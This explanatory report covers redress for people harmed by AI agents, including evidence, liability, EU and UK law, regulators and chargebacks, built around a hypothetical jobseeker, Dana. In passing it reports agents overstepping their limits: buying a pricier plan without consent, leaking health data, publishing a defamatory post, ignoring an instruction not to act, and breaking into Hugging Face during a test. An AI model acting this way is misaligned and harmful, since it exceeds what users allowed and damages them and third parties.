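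Low stakes, stress and distrust could also explain why people leave. Rohan had only A$140 at stake, but people who mainly wanted their money back were less likely than others to withdraw. Among people whose complaints lasted more than 45 days, 37% found the process very stressful, compared with 21% of those with shorter complaints, but complicated complaints would be slower and more stressful under any system. People who never complained also trusted financial firms less. Only 32% of them thought that these firms fix mistakes fairly and efficiently, compared with 44% of complainants. But the researchers asked about trust afterwards, so refunds may have raised it among complainants.

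Pleasence and Balmer looked at more than 3,800 legal problems for the Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulation of lawyers in England and Wales. According to Legal Futures' *Fewer than one in ten people with legal problems see a lawyer*, they concluded that doing nothing was sometimes "entirely rational", but that a significant minority of cases were due to helplessness and powerlessness. A simpler system might help people who felt helpless or powerless, but it would make little difference to those who had judged correctly that the problem wasn't worth the trouble.

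Scopelliti and Estes's experiment with online lessons is the only randomised evidence on this question. It supports the view that not knowing where to go holds people back, but it did not vary the number of bodies.

Fragmentation probably drives some people away, but nobody has shown that it is the main reason people give up. Merging ombudsmen would not help most of those who give up if firms could still ignore customers for weeks.

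The Australians at least knew which firm to complain to, and that firm had to belong to an outside scheme. Each of the companies in Dana's case could keep her waiting for weeks and then tell her, possibly in good faith, that the mistake was someone else's.

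## Can a harmed person find out what an AI agent did and who is responsible?

Dana would need evidence to answer a company that blames someone else. Gathering evidence is one of four steps in seeking redress for harm by an AI system. The others are noticing the harm, choosing where to take the claim, and deciding whether to accept the outcome or appeal.

The evidence has to show that an AI system was involved, what it did, that this caused the loss, and who is responsible. Someone harmed by an agent may know none of this, unlike a customer given the wrong change in a shop, who knows what happened and who is responsible before leaving.

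### Did an AI system play a part?

In February 2017 the city of Pittsburgh began using an algorithm to predict where crimes would happen. The public first heard about it in October 2018, when university researchers published a paper. Anyone it harmed in those 20 months would not have known there was an algorithm to complain about.

Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) cites surveys in which more than 80% of US employers used AI tools in hiring. Few job applicants have sued over these tools, and experts think one reason is that many do not know when an employer has used AI.

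Some people find out by experiment. Each rejection by iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, would have looked ordinary on its own, but one rejected woman applied again with a later date of birth and otherwise the same details, and got an interview. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces workplace discrimination law, then sued the company, alleging that its software had rejected more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023.

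*Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), an early order from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, records Derek Mobley's allegation that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none of them. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m. Judge Rita Lin accepted that a rejection in the middle of the night made an automated decision plausible, which is all a claimant has to show at that stage. An employer could remove this clue by delaying rejection emails until the morning.

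More than two years later, the two sides still disagree about whether AI assessed most of the people in the age group, which includes only people who were "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" by Workday's AI features. Workday argues, according to Bot Mutiny, that applicants describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that had not. This may mean the features made little difference, but applicants' accounts could hardly reveal a difference if there was one, because most job applications end in rejection or silence anyway. Records of which applications the software scored would be much better evidence, but applicants have no copies of them.

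The EU's AI Act includes a duty to tell people when a high-risk AI system, such as software that screens job applicants, helps to make a decision about them. It also gives them a right to an explanation of the system's role. However, people can easily miss the notice if it is one sentence in a long privacy policy.

### What did it do?

An agent can leave a much better record of a mistake than a person does. If a clerk had moved Dana to the £45 plan, the clerk would have to remember the reason months later, and might have a motive to misremember it. An agent's software can log the instructions the agent received, the pages it read, and each action it took, with the exact time. In Summer Yue's case, a full log would show when the instruction not to act was lost.

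Investigators can also rerun the event. They could give a screening agent Dana's application a hundred times with her illness mentioned and a hundred times without it, then compare the results. This test wouldn't work on a human recruiter, who would soon notice the repeated applications.

This works less well if the company has since updated the agent or deleted the old version. The log may also record that an application scored 34 out of 100 without recording why. Some agents write out their reasoning, but that text may not reflect what produced the decision. A company that keeps the only copy of a log could also change it.

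A log also doesn't help someone who cannot tell whose agent it was. An agent identifier would be a code, like a car's number plate, that an agent presents to the websites and people it deals with. If MJ Rathbun had carried one, Scott Shambaugh could have reported the code and a registry could have traced the owner without making the owner's name public. But somebody would have to run the registry, and websites would have to turn away agents without a valid code, because otherwise the owners most likely to cause trouble would leave it off.

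At present, several parties usually hold different parts of the evidence:

| Who | What their records could show | What they may not show |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Messages, emails, bank statements | What the agent did between the request and the result |
| The company that runs the agent | Its instructions, settings and actions | What other companies did with the information it sent |
| The developer of the underlying model, if different | Known faults, test results, changes to the model | How the deployer set up the agent |
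| The business at the other end, such as an employer | What arrived, and what its own software did next | Why the agent sent it |

Users often have the smallest part of the record of what an AI system did. Bot Mutiny describes a lawsuit against Google over a 13-year-old's conversations with its chatbot, Gemini. The claim relies on a school's logs of what the girl typed, which include Gemini's replies only where she pasted or repeated them, and the complaint accuses Google of suppressing the rest. Moffatt had better evidence against Air Canada because he had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. When an Instagram user described a troubling exchange with a chatbot run by the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, one of its executives accused the user of lying, then deleted the comment and retracted the accusation. Unlike a chatbot's user, someone whose agent works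 in the background may have nothing on screen to save.

People can demand some of the missing records. In Britain and the EU, anyone can ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, usually free of charge, and it normally has a month to reply. In 2021 an Amsterdam court ordered the ride-hailing company Ola, under data protection law, to explain to drivers how its automated system had decided on penalties and deductions from their pay.

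Companies can resist disclosure by claiming that how a system works is a trade secret. Teachers in Houston, Texas, risked losing their jobs over scores from an algorithm whose maker refused to disclose how it worked. They sued the school district, a federal judge allowed their claim of unfair procedure to go ahead, and the district settled. The teachers had a union to bring the case, but a lone app user has no such support.

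The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems require companies to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Someone who takes a year to connect an injury with an app may find that the company has lawfully deleted the evidence.

### Did it cause the loss?

Even a perfect log of the screening agent's actions would not prove that they were the reason Dana did not get the job. The employer could reply that 80 people had applied and that she would not have got an interview anyway.

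Examining many cases together can help show what happened, and sometimes it shows that a suspicion was wrong. In 2019 customers complained that the Apple Card had given women lower credit limits than men with similar finances, and that appealing to the company did not help. Customers could not test for discrimination using only their own and their spouses' accounts, but New York's financial regulator obtained data on nearly 400,000 applicants and found no unlawful discrimination.

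Mobley's lawyers need evidence of this kind too. He is relying on disparate impact, which means that a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. He has to identify the practice and show that it caused a disadvantage. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday says the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data the two sides had exchanged did not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. If that is right, the applicants claiming age discrimination, the largest group in the case, still lack their most important evidence.

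Other shared faults are much easier to prove. If 200,000 people moved in the same month to a plan that cost three times as much, and none of them had sent a message asking for it, few judges would believe they had all chosen it.

### Can a company blame the AI?

Courts have so far been unsympathetic to companies that try to avoid responsibility for their software. In Moffatt's case, the Canadian tribunal found Air Canada negligent for not taking reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The correct rule was elsewhere on the airline's website, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and the chatbot had only given advice. Still, it would be odd to hold a company responsible for what its software told a customer but not for what the software did with the customer's money.

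Mobley's claim is harder because he is suing the software's maker, not the employers who turned him down. US discrimination laws cover employers and "any agent" of an employer. An agent in this legal sense is a person or company that acts on the employer's behalf. Judge Lin ruled that Workday could count as one because employers had allegedly handed it part of their traditional job of rejecting applicants and choosing whom to move forward. A company that makes spreadsheets would not count, even if an employer used its software to filter out everyone over 40, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

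Judge Lin asked Workday's lawyers to imagine a vendor that sold employers a tool it knew would reject everyone who had attended a historically Black college, and did not tell the employers. The employers would not have intended to discriminate, so if the law did not cover the vendor, it seemed that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin thought the law included the word "agent" to close this gap.

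The judge dismissed Mobley's claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had meant to discriminate, but let the disparate impact claims continue. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to go forward for a group, though Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that Mobley only had to clear a "low bar" at that point.

This year's arguments have been about which laws apply. HR Dive (2026) reported in March that the applicants had revised their complaint to stress that Workday designs and controls its tools from California. In June, Lin ruled that California's discrimination law could therefore cover people who lived and applied for work elsewhere. Claims Journal reports that she also allowed a claim to proceed that the software treats gaps in someone's work history as a sign of disability. Workday denies the claims and says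 its technology assesses only job qualifications.

Two US states limit the use of AI as a legal defence. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from using the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly to blame, so the person suing has as much to prove as before. Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims since 1 October 2026, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

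### What if the contract puts the risk on the user?

Companies often try to settle in advance who is responsible. Their terms may make users responsible for whatever an agent does in their name, limit compensation to the fees paid, or send disputes to private arbitration. Contracts between companies can also require a deployer to cover the developer's losses, or the reverse. The harmed person never sees those contracts, but they can determine which company contests the claim most strongly.

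Such terms are not always enforceable. Bot Mutiny reports that xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, failed to force customers into arbitration over the automatic renewal of their subscriptions, because a judge found that the notice of the terms on the sign-up page was not conspicuous enough. In Britain, an unfair term does not bind a consumer, and a business cannot use a contract to escape liability for negligently causing death or injury. Many people will not know this, and someone may still drop a complaint because of a term that no court would enforce.

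### What do the EU's new product rules change?

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Under the directive, software counts as a product, whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud, and the company that develops an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A major update can count as a new product.

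An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

The process under the European Union's directive is designed to help people who lack evidence. Once a claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, if necessary in a form that is easy to understand, while protecting trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose this evidence, or if the claimant shows an obvious malfunction or a breach of safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage. According to the directive's explanatory notes, such breaches include the lack of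 a legally required means of logging the product's operation.

Once the claimant proves a defect, the court must presume that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. If the product is very complex and the claimant would find it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link even after disclosure, they only need to show that the defect or link is likely. The notes give the example of a claim that would otherwise require someone to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The company can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

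Several other rules would help people harmed by agents. Companies cannot use contract terms to exclude this liability. If two manufacturers are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from either. An injured person has three years to sue from when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and which company is liable. In most cases the right to sue expires after ten years.

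But the directive covers only death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. Purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not qualify on their own, so neither the man who received the $31 eggs nor a rejected jobseeker could use it. Someone whose agent deleted their family photos could claim only if they did not also use the photos for work and could not recover them for free. The rules also exclude free, open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, including many of the agents people run at home.

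One defence could cause trouble in AI cases. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. AI developers often say they cannot predict everything their models will do. Yet the notes also state that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. Courts will have to decide how to reconcile this with the defence.

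### Why did the EU drop its AI liability law?

The European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have covered claims based on fault, including some for losses that the product rules leave out. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. They could also have presumed a causal link if a company had broken a relevant legal duty and the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced what the AI did.

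The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) records the formal withdrawal that October.

The proposal was already in difficulty. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the Parliament's consumer protection committee had called the proposal premature and unnecessary and wanted it rejected, but Poland, which then chaired meetings of member states, was willing to keep working on it. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* links the decision to technology companies' demands for simpler rules. The announcement came shortly after the US vice president, JD Vance, criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's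 *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) suggests that American opposition may have influenced the Commission, but the proposal's prospects were poor before the summit.

The new product rules already cover injuries, so critics of the withdrawn proposal had reason to say it overlapped with them. But the withdrawal leaves people claiming for discrimination or financial loss to rely on other EU laws and on 27 sets of national rules, which differ in how much evidence a court can make a company disclose.

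### Should the developer or the deployer pay?

The argument for making developers liable is mainly that they designed the system, know most about its faults and can fix them for every customer at once. A restaurant that rents a booking agent cannot inspect the model inside it. If each deployer were liable only for its own customers, the developer of a faulty agent might face no claims and have less reason to fix the fault.

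Deployers choose what an agent is for, what it can spend, what data it can see and whether a person checks its work. The same model could be harmless in one company and dangerous in another that had switched off every confirmation. Workday relies on this argument in its defence. The harmed person is also more likely to know the deployer's name. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* notes that the Commission's July 2024 redraft of the AI Liability Directive would have placed more responsibility on companies that deploy AI.

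Both arguments are about which company should ultimately bear the cost, and a harmed person should not have to settle that before being paid. When both companies contributed to the harm, it would be better to let the person claim the full amount from either one and leave the companies to divide the bill. The EU's product rules already work this way between manufacturers. The main objection is that a small deployer could end up paying for a large developer's mistake, especially if its contract prevents it from recovering the money. That is a good reason to restrict such contracts. It would be far less reasonable to ask Dana to work out whether the fault was in the model or the settings, since she has access to neither.

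### Which of Dana's claims could she prove?

The £30 would be the easiest. Her bank statement shows the payment, and the company would have to show that she had agreed to the new plan. It might point to a term that lets the agent make purchases for her, but a term that let a company's own agent move customers onto a more expensive plan without asking may well be unfair. She would not need to know what went wrong in the software.

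She could probably prove the privacy breach as well, because the employers would have copies of what the agent sent them. The job-search company would have to justify sharing her health history, and a consent box she ticked when signing up might not be specific enough. Compensation is less certain. *Judicial Uncertainties and Current Issues in the Compensation of Non Material Damages* (Arpali, 2026) explains that under EU data protection law, a person must prove damage and a causal link as well as a breach to be compensated. Courts have struggled to separate real harm, such as a justified fear of misuse, from everyday inconvenience. British law also requires proof of damage.

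The rejected application would be the hardest. Dana would first have to suspect that software had rejected her, then ask the employer for her data and hope that it included a score and some reasons. Under British discrimination law, if she could establish facts that suggested discrimination, the employer would have to prove that it had not discriminated. Testing the screening agent on her application with and without her illness could supply those facts, but she would probably need a tribunal's order to get such a test. The employer could not escape liability by blaming the software. It is less clear whether the software's maker would also be liable, since the ruling in Mobley's case does not bind a British tribunal.

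Everyone would accept that Dana was injured, but they would dispute the cause. The job-search company's log should show that her medical restriction was in her profile but missing from the booking. The company could say that the supervisor should have asked about her health, and the employer could say that it relied on the booking. If both were negligent and caused the same injury, English law would let her recover full compensation from either.

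If Dana lived in the EU and the agent was new enough, she could also claim under the new product rules without having to prove that the company that made it was negligent. Britain still has a 1987 Act based on the old European rules, and it is unclear whether software on its own counts as a product under that Act. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, began reviewing the Act in 2025.

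The same fault caused the overcharge, the privacy breach and the injury, so one log could help to prove all three. But Dana has no single procedure for obtaining that log and using it to prove each one.

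## Where can a harmed person complain today, and what can each body order?

No single body in Britain could hear all four of Dana's complaints. She would have nine bodies to choose from. Only her bank, an employment tribunal and a court could get her money in response to her own complaint. The table gives the rules for England and Wales.

| Body | Dana's harm | Cost to her | Time limit | Does it decide her case? | Can it award her money? |
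|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her bank (card refund) | The extra £30 | Free | Usually 120 days | Yes | Yes, up to the amount she paid |
| Information Commissioner's Office | Her health history | Free | About three months from the company's last full reply | It gives an opinion | No |
| Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | The extra £30 | Free | None | No | Only through an order covering all affected customers |
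| Equality and Human Rights Commission | The rejection | Free | None | No | No |
| Office for Product Safety and Standards | The injury | Free | None | No | No |
| Health and Safety Executive | The injury | Free | None | No | No |
| Acas, then an employment tribunal | The rejection | Free | Three months, or six once a 2025 Act takes effect | The tribunal does | Yes, with no upper limit for discrimination |
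| County court, small claims | The extra £30, and compensation for the privacy breach | About £60 for a £30 claim, repaid if she wins | Six years | Yes | Yes, up to £10,000 |
| County court, injury claim | The injury | Rises with the sum claimed | Three years | Yes | Yes |

### What the regulators can do for her

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, expects people to complain to the company first. Since June 2026 companies have had to acknowledge these complaints within 30 days. If Dana is unhappy with the company's answer, the ICO can say whether it thinks the company broke the law. It can also order the company to correct or delete data, and fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Dana would have to go to court for compensation.

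The ICO could also help with the rejected application, though few people would think to ask it. If software alone rejects someone for a job, British data protection law lets them ask for a person to review the decision. This may be the remedy Dana wants most, and she could request it with one letter to the employer. If the employer refused, she could complain to the ICO.

On 4 February 2026, three regulators described their work on AI to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. In the transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026), William Malcolm of the ICO said that new powers will let it compel witnesses and make a company pay for an outside expert's technical report. The ICO could therefore obtain the agent's log and have someone interpret it, which Dana could not do alone. But Malcolm also said that the ICO has to put its resources where they have the most impact, so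 it might not pursue one jobseeker's complaint.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) uses complaints to help decide which firms to investigate, but it doesn't settle individual disputes. Since April 2025 it has been able to rule, without going to court, that a firm has broken consumer law, fine the firm and order it to compensate customers. A single complaint is unlikely to start an investigation, but a few thousand similar ones might.

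In March 2026 the CMA published a research paper on AI agents and consumers, and a guide for businesses that use agents. In an article on the two papers, the law firm Bristows advises businesses to make sure their agents apply customers' refund rights correctly, test the agents on realistic cases, and have people review the agents' decisions where necessary. Bristows also notes that the CMA did not discuss whether an AI agent is a legal "agent", and that the CMA raised no doubts about the validity of contracts that AI agents make. Dana therefore shouldn't count on arguing that software can't make a binding contract.

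The guide is for businesses and gives customers no new place to complain. New subscription rules, which Bristows expects in spring 2027, should help someone like Dana more. They will require firms to send renewal reminders, one of which might have alerted her to the £45.

The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) can demand evidence from an employer whose software seems to discriminate, but it doesn't rule on individual complaints. It can support court or tribunal cases, and does so for a small number of people, including an Uber Eats driver who could not log on to work because facial recognition software failed to recognise him. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the EHRC, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that people need to know where to go to get a problem resolved. She said it had been very difficult for the driver to find any route other than court, which he could not have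 afforded alone.

The EHRC is unlikely to support many more such cases on its present budget. Stephenson said the government set the budget at £17.1 million in 2012, which was then the minimum the EHRC needed to do its legal duties, and had not raised it since. She called this a 35% cut over ten years and expected only a small increase in the coming year.

Dana might complain about the injury to the Office for Product Safety and Standards, which can have dangerous goods taken off sale. But it deals mostly with physical products, so a booking app may fall outside its remit. The Health and Safety Executive, which covers safety at work, is a more obvious choice. It could investigate how the second employer ran the trial shift and could order changes, but it leaves compensation to the courts and has much less to do with the company whose agent made the booking.

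### Does anything fall between them?

The committee asked the regulators whether any harm from AI fell outside all their remits. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom, the communications regulator, replied, "Nothing immediately springs to mind," but added that some AI chatbots and image generators did not fit squarely within the online safety rules.

Breeze's answer is about right for Dana, since each of her harms is within, or close to, some regulator's remit. But even when a harm is within its remit, a regulator may not have to do anything for the person harmed, and the regulators in the table were set up mainly to change how companies behave.

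Someone in Scott Shambaugh's position would find a clearer gap. Breeze said that Ofcom's online safety powers cover platforms where users share content, search services and pornography sites, and that for adults they extend only to illegal content. A false and hurtful blog post by an agent would often be on a site those powers don't cover, and would often not be a crime. A victim in England could sue for libel, normally within a year, but libel cases are expensive and the victim would first have to find out who to sue. Asking the ICO to have false personal details corrected would be cheaper, but someone would still have to identify the agent's owner.

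Agents also make it harder to tell which regulator should act. Malcolm told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that it is often hard to see where in a chain of companies an automated decision was made, or even whether it was made in the UK.

The ICO, Ofcom, the CMA and the Financial Conduct Authority belong to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which shares expertise and recently gathered the industry's views on AI agents. Handling complaints together is not among the five priorities Breeze listed for the forum. The EHRC is not a member, although it has worked with the forum on a project about fairness in AI. Breeze thought four members was about right because a larger group is harder to coordinate. That is reasonable for a policy forum, but the four members do not include the regulators for two of Dana's four harms, the rejection and the injury.

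Baroness Chakrabarti said her committee had received a lot of evidence in favour of a single AI regulator, and compared the idea to a medicines regulator. Stephenson replied that the government should first fund the existing regulators properly. The comparison is also limited for people seeking redress, because Britain's medicines regulator can refuse to approve a drug and collects reports of side effects, but doesn't compensate patients.

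### The tribunal and the court

An employment tribunal would hear Dana's discrimination claim against the first employer. Before making it, she would have to notify Acas, a public body that tries to settle workplace disputes. The time limit for claiming stops running while Acas tries, which can take up to 12 weeks. If that fails, she can file a claim without paying a fee. The tribunal could award compensation, including for hurt feelings, and recommend that the employer change its practices, but it could not make the employer hire her.

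The time limit would be a serious problem. It has long been three months, and the Employment Rights Act 2025 provides for an increase to six. An employer has a month to answer a request for personal data, so Dana could use up a third of a three-month limit waiting to learn whether software had scored her application. The limit normally runs from the rejection, even if she only began to suspect the software later. A tribunal can accept a late discrimination claim if it thinks that fair, but she could not rely on this. Even a claim made in time may take more than a year to reach a hearing.

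Dana could take her £30 claim to the small claims track of the county court, which is meant for people without lawyers. She would pay about £35 to start and £27 more if there was a hearing, about twice what she had lost. She would get the fees back if she won, and people on low incomes can apply not to pay them. Before any hearing, the court would send both sides to free telephone mediation. Few people would go to court for £30, but Dana could also claim compensation for the privacy breach in the same case.

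Dana would probably need a separate procedure for her injury. Most injury claims can go on the small claims track only if the injury itself is worth £1,500 or less. Above that, she would want a lawyer, perhaps one who charges only if she wins.

### How many forms is that?

If Dana tried every route, she would write to the job-search company and both employers, then deal with nine bodies and fill in at least nine forms.

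Four of the forms, to the CMA, the EHRC and the two safety regulators, would not get her a decision on her own case. The other five would go to her bank, the ICO, Acas, the tribunal and the court. She would have to track at least four time limits that start on different days: 120 days from the payment, three months from the company's last reply, three or six months from the rejection, and three years from the injury.

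A good lawyer could reduce the list to two cases. One county court case against the job-search company could cover the overcharge, the privacy breach and the injury. The rejection would need a separate case, because only a tribunal can hear claims about discrimination in hiring. Someone without a lawyer is unlikely to know that two cases are enough, and a lawyer would cost more than most of the claims are worth.

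### If Dana lived in the EU

Elsewhere there are fewer familiar names but much the same division of work.

| Body | Dana's harm | Cost to her | Time limit | Does it decide her case? | Can it award her money? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: data protection authority | Her health history | Free | Varies by country | Yes | No |
| EU: market surveillance authority under the AI Act | The rejection | Free | None in the Act | No | No |
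| US: Federal Trade Commission | The overcharge and her health history | Free | None | No | Only if it wins refunds for affected customers |
| US: Equal Employment Opportunity Commission | The rejection | Free | 180 days, or 300 in most states | It investigates and tries to settle | It cannot order a private employer to pay |
| US: Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | A dispute with her bank or card company | Free | None | It passes the complaint to the company | No |
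| US: state attorney general | The overcharge and her health history | Free | Varies by state | Some offices mediate | Only if the state wins refunds |

An EU data protection authority has powers much like the ICO's. It must tell Dana within three months about the progress or outcome of her complaint, but, as with the ICO, only a court can order compensation.

Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone with grounds to think that a company has broken the Act can also complain to a market surveillance authority, a public body that checks whether products on sale follow the rules. The complainant need not have been harmed. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but the article does not require it to decide who was right or to get the complainant a remedy.

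Article 86 would be more useful to a rejected jobseeker. It applies when an organisation uses a high-risk AI system, such as hiring software, to help make a decision that significantly affects someone. If that person thinks the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The explanation could give Dana the evidence she needs to challenge her rejection, but it wouldn't itself reverse the decision.

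Under the Act's original timetable, both articles were to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law then postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, to 2 December 2027, according to Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide from a company that helps merchants contest card refunds. People can already use Article 85 to complain about breaches of the rules now in force, for example by a company that hides that its chatbot is an AI. It is less certain that they can use Article 86, because it covers only high-risk systems and an employer could argue that it owes no explanation until the rules for those systems begin.

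The EU chose to send people to existing bodies. The European Ombudsman's *Closing note on the Strategic Initiative concerning the impact of artificial intelligence*, written while the Act was still a draft, lists as an advantage that the public would not have to deal with "new and unknown authorities". It adds that the authorities' powers might overlap and that they would need to cooperate closely. People already know some of these bodies, but Dana would still have to work out which one to approach.

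### What would the Digital Fairness Act add?

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal published on 11 November, contains the first EU rules written specifically for agents that buy things. It would replace 27 national versions of the EU's rules on unfair commercial practices with one regulation.

Article 26 covers agents that make contracts for consumers. On first use, the consumer would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, only some (such as those above a certain price) or none, and could change this setting at any time. *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (Legal 500, 2026), by two lawyers at the Irish firm William Fry, highlights a stricter rule. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest with the seller, the agent must disclose this and ask for confirmation, whatever setting the consumer chose.

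This rule might well have prevented Dana's overcharge. The company that ran her agent also sold the £45 plan, which is a clear conflict of interest. Under the rule, she would have been asked about the plan rather than billed for it. The rule would not address the other three harms, because they did not come from a contract that the agent made for her as a consumer.

Public authorities would still be mainly responsible for enforcing the Digital Fairness Act. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the Commission could investigate large cross-border cases itself and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. A breach would also automatically count as an unfair commercial practice, so consumers could use the existing remedies for such practices. Under the present rules, these include compensation and a price reduction, but consumers usually have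 to ask a national court for them.

The proposal would also widen who counts as a vulnerable consumer. The present rules refer to infirmity, age and credulity. The new wording, which the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog quotes, adds a "specific misfortune or circumstance" serious enough to impair someone's judgement. A person looking for work while recovering from an accident might qualify.

Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser to the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal leaves too much of the work to users. She is criticising the whole proposal, but her point applies well to Article 26, because someone who finds confirmations a nuisance and turns them off on the first day loses most of the protection. Asking before a purchase is still less trouble for everyone than disputing it afterwards. The Commission estimates that the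 whole package would prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers each year, including the value of their time.

The European Parliament and the member states have not yet agreed on a text. The rules would apply only 12 months after entering into force, so they will come too late for anyone harmed this year or next.

### If Dana lived in the US

An American Dana would probably report the overcharge to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. The FTC adds such reports to a database that it and other agencies use to find companies to investigate, but it doesn't take up individual disputes. It can win refunds in court, but in 2021 the Supreme Court took away the legal power it had used most often to get them. Chargeflow reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in September 2026 that it was not the time for new laws on AI agents, and warned companies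 not to use agents to avoid blame.

She would also report the release of her health history to the FTC or her state's attorney general. The main federal health privacy law covers doctors, hospitals and insurers, but rarely a job-search app.

She would complain about her rejection to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), and for most federal discrimination claims she would have to do so before suing. The EEOC can investigate, try to arrange a settlement and occasionally sue the employer itself. It usually closes a case by giving the worker a notice that allows them to sue within 90 days. In September 2025 it told staff to close complaints based on disparate impact, the theory Derek Mobley is relying on against Workday. Workers can still take such claims to court, but without the agency's investigators they have to gather the evidence themselves, which is the hardest part of a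 case about software.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau would be relevant only if Dana had a dispute with her bank or card company. It forwards complaints to the company and publishes many of them, which gives the company a reason to answer. She would claim for the injury through her state's workers' compensation system, if the state counted a trial shift as employment.

State attorneys general have been more willing than federal agencies to take AI companies to court. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI because the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*.

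A state brings a case like this on behalf of the public. It can ask for penalties, which go to public funds, and for an order that makes the company change its conduct. It can often ask for restitution for people who lost money too, but it doesn't have to. Even if California wins on every point, an individual who suffered a loss might still have to sue OpenAI separately. The suit may do more to prevent future harm than refunds would, but a harmed person can't rely on it for redress.

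### Asking the bank for the money back

Dana's quickest route to her £30 is a chargeback, which many people wouldn't think of as a complaint. It is a card refund that the customer's bank obtains from the seller. The customer tells the bank what was wrong with the payment, for example that they did not agree to it or that the goods never came. The bank sends the claim through the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, and the seller's bank takes the money back from the seller. The seller can accept this or send evidence that the charge was right. If the two banks still disagree, the network decides.

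People can dispute a payment with their bank without naming a law or finding a regulator. This helps a lot because only about one person in ten describes their problem as legal. Dana could open her banking app, select the £45 payment and say that she had agreed to pay £15.

Chargebacks return only money paid by card, so they would do nothing about Dana's health history, rejection or injury. The company might also close her account in response. In Britain, chargebacks rest mainly on the card networks' rules, not on a legal right. Credit card customers also have a legal claim against the card company, but only for items costing more than £100.

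The system is also designed for disputes in which the seller is at fault. That works for Dana, because the company that ran the agent also took the payment. In the case of Geoffrey Fowler's $31 eggs, the shop delivered what Operator had ordered and OpenAI's software made the mistake, but a chargeback would have taken the money from the shop.

Whether a customer "authorised" an agent's purchase is a harder question. US law limits what people lose when a stranger uses their debit card, but people who give their card to someone who then spends more than agreed may have to bear the loss. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a US trade body, warns that the same could apply to people who give their card details to an AI agent. Banks have an interest here because they would otherwise bear some of the loss, but Chargeflow, which works for merchants, also found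 no official guidance on the point.

Card networks have so far protected customers beyond what the law requires, including by promising that they pay nothing for unauthorised transactions. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that this protection might not last if agents start paying by other means. Merchants pay fees to accept cards, and some technology companies are building payment systems that avoid those fees. An agent told to find the lowest price might choose one of these systems and give up its user's chargeback rights for a small saving.

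The card networks are also writing rules for agents. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) reports that Visa released a framework on 18 April 2026. Chargeflow reports that the 24 October edition of Visa's rulebook makes the cardholder responsible for anything an "Agentic Payment Provider" does. The rules also require the company running the agent to get the cardholder's consent, buy only within limits the cardholder has set, put an expiry date on instructions, and keep an order confirmation available for at least 120 days. They do not create a separate procedure for disputes about agents.

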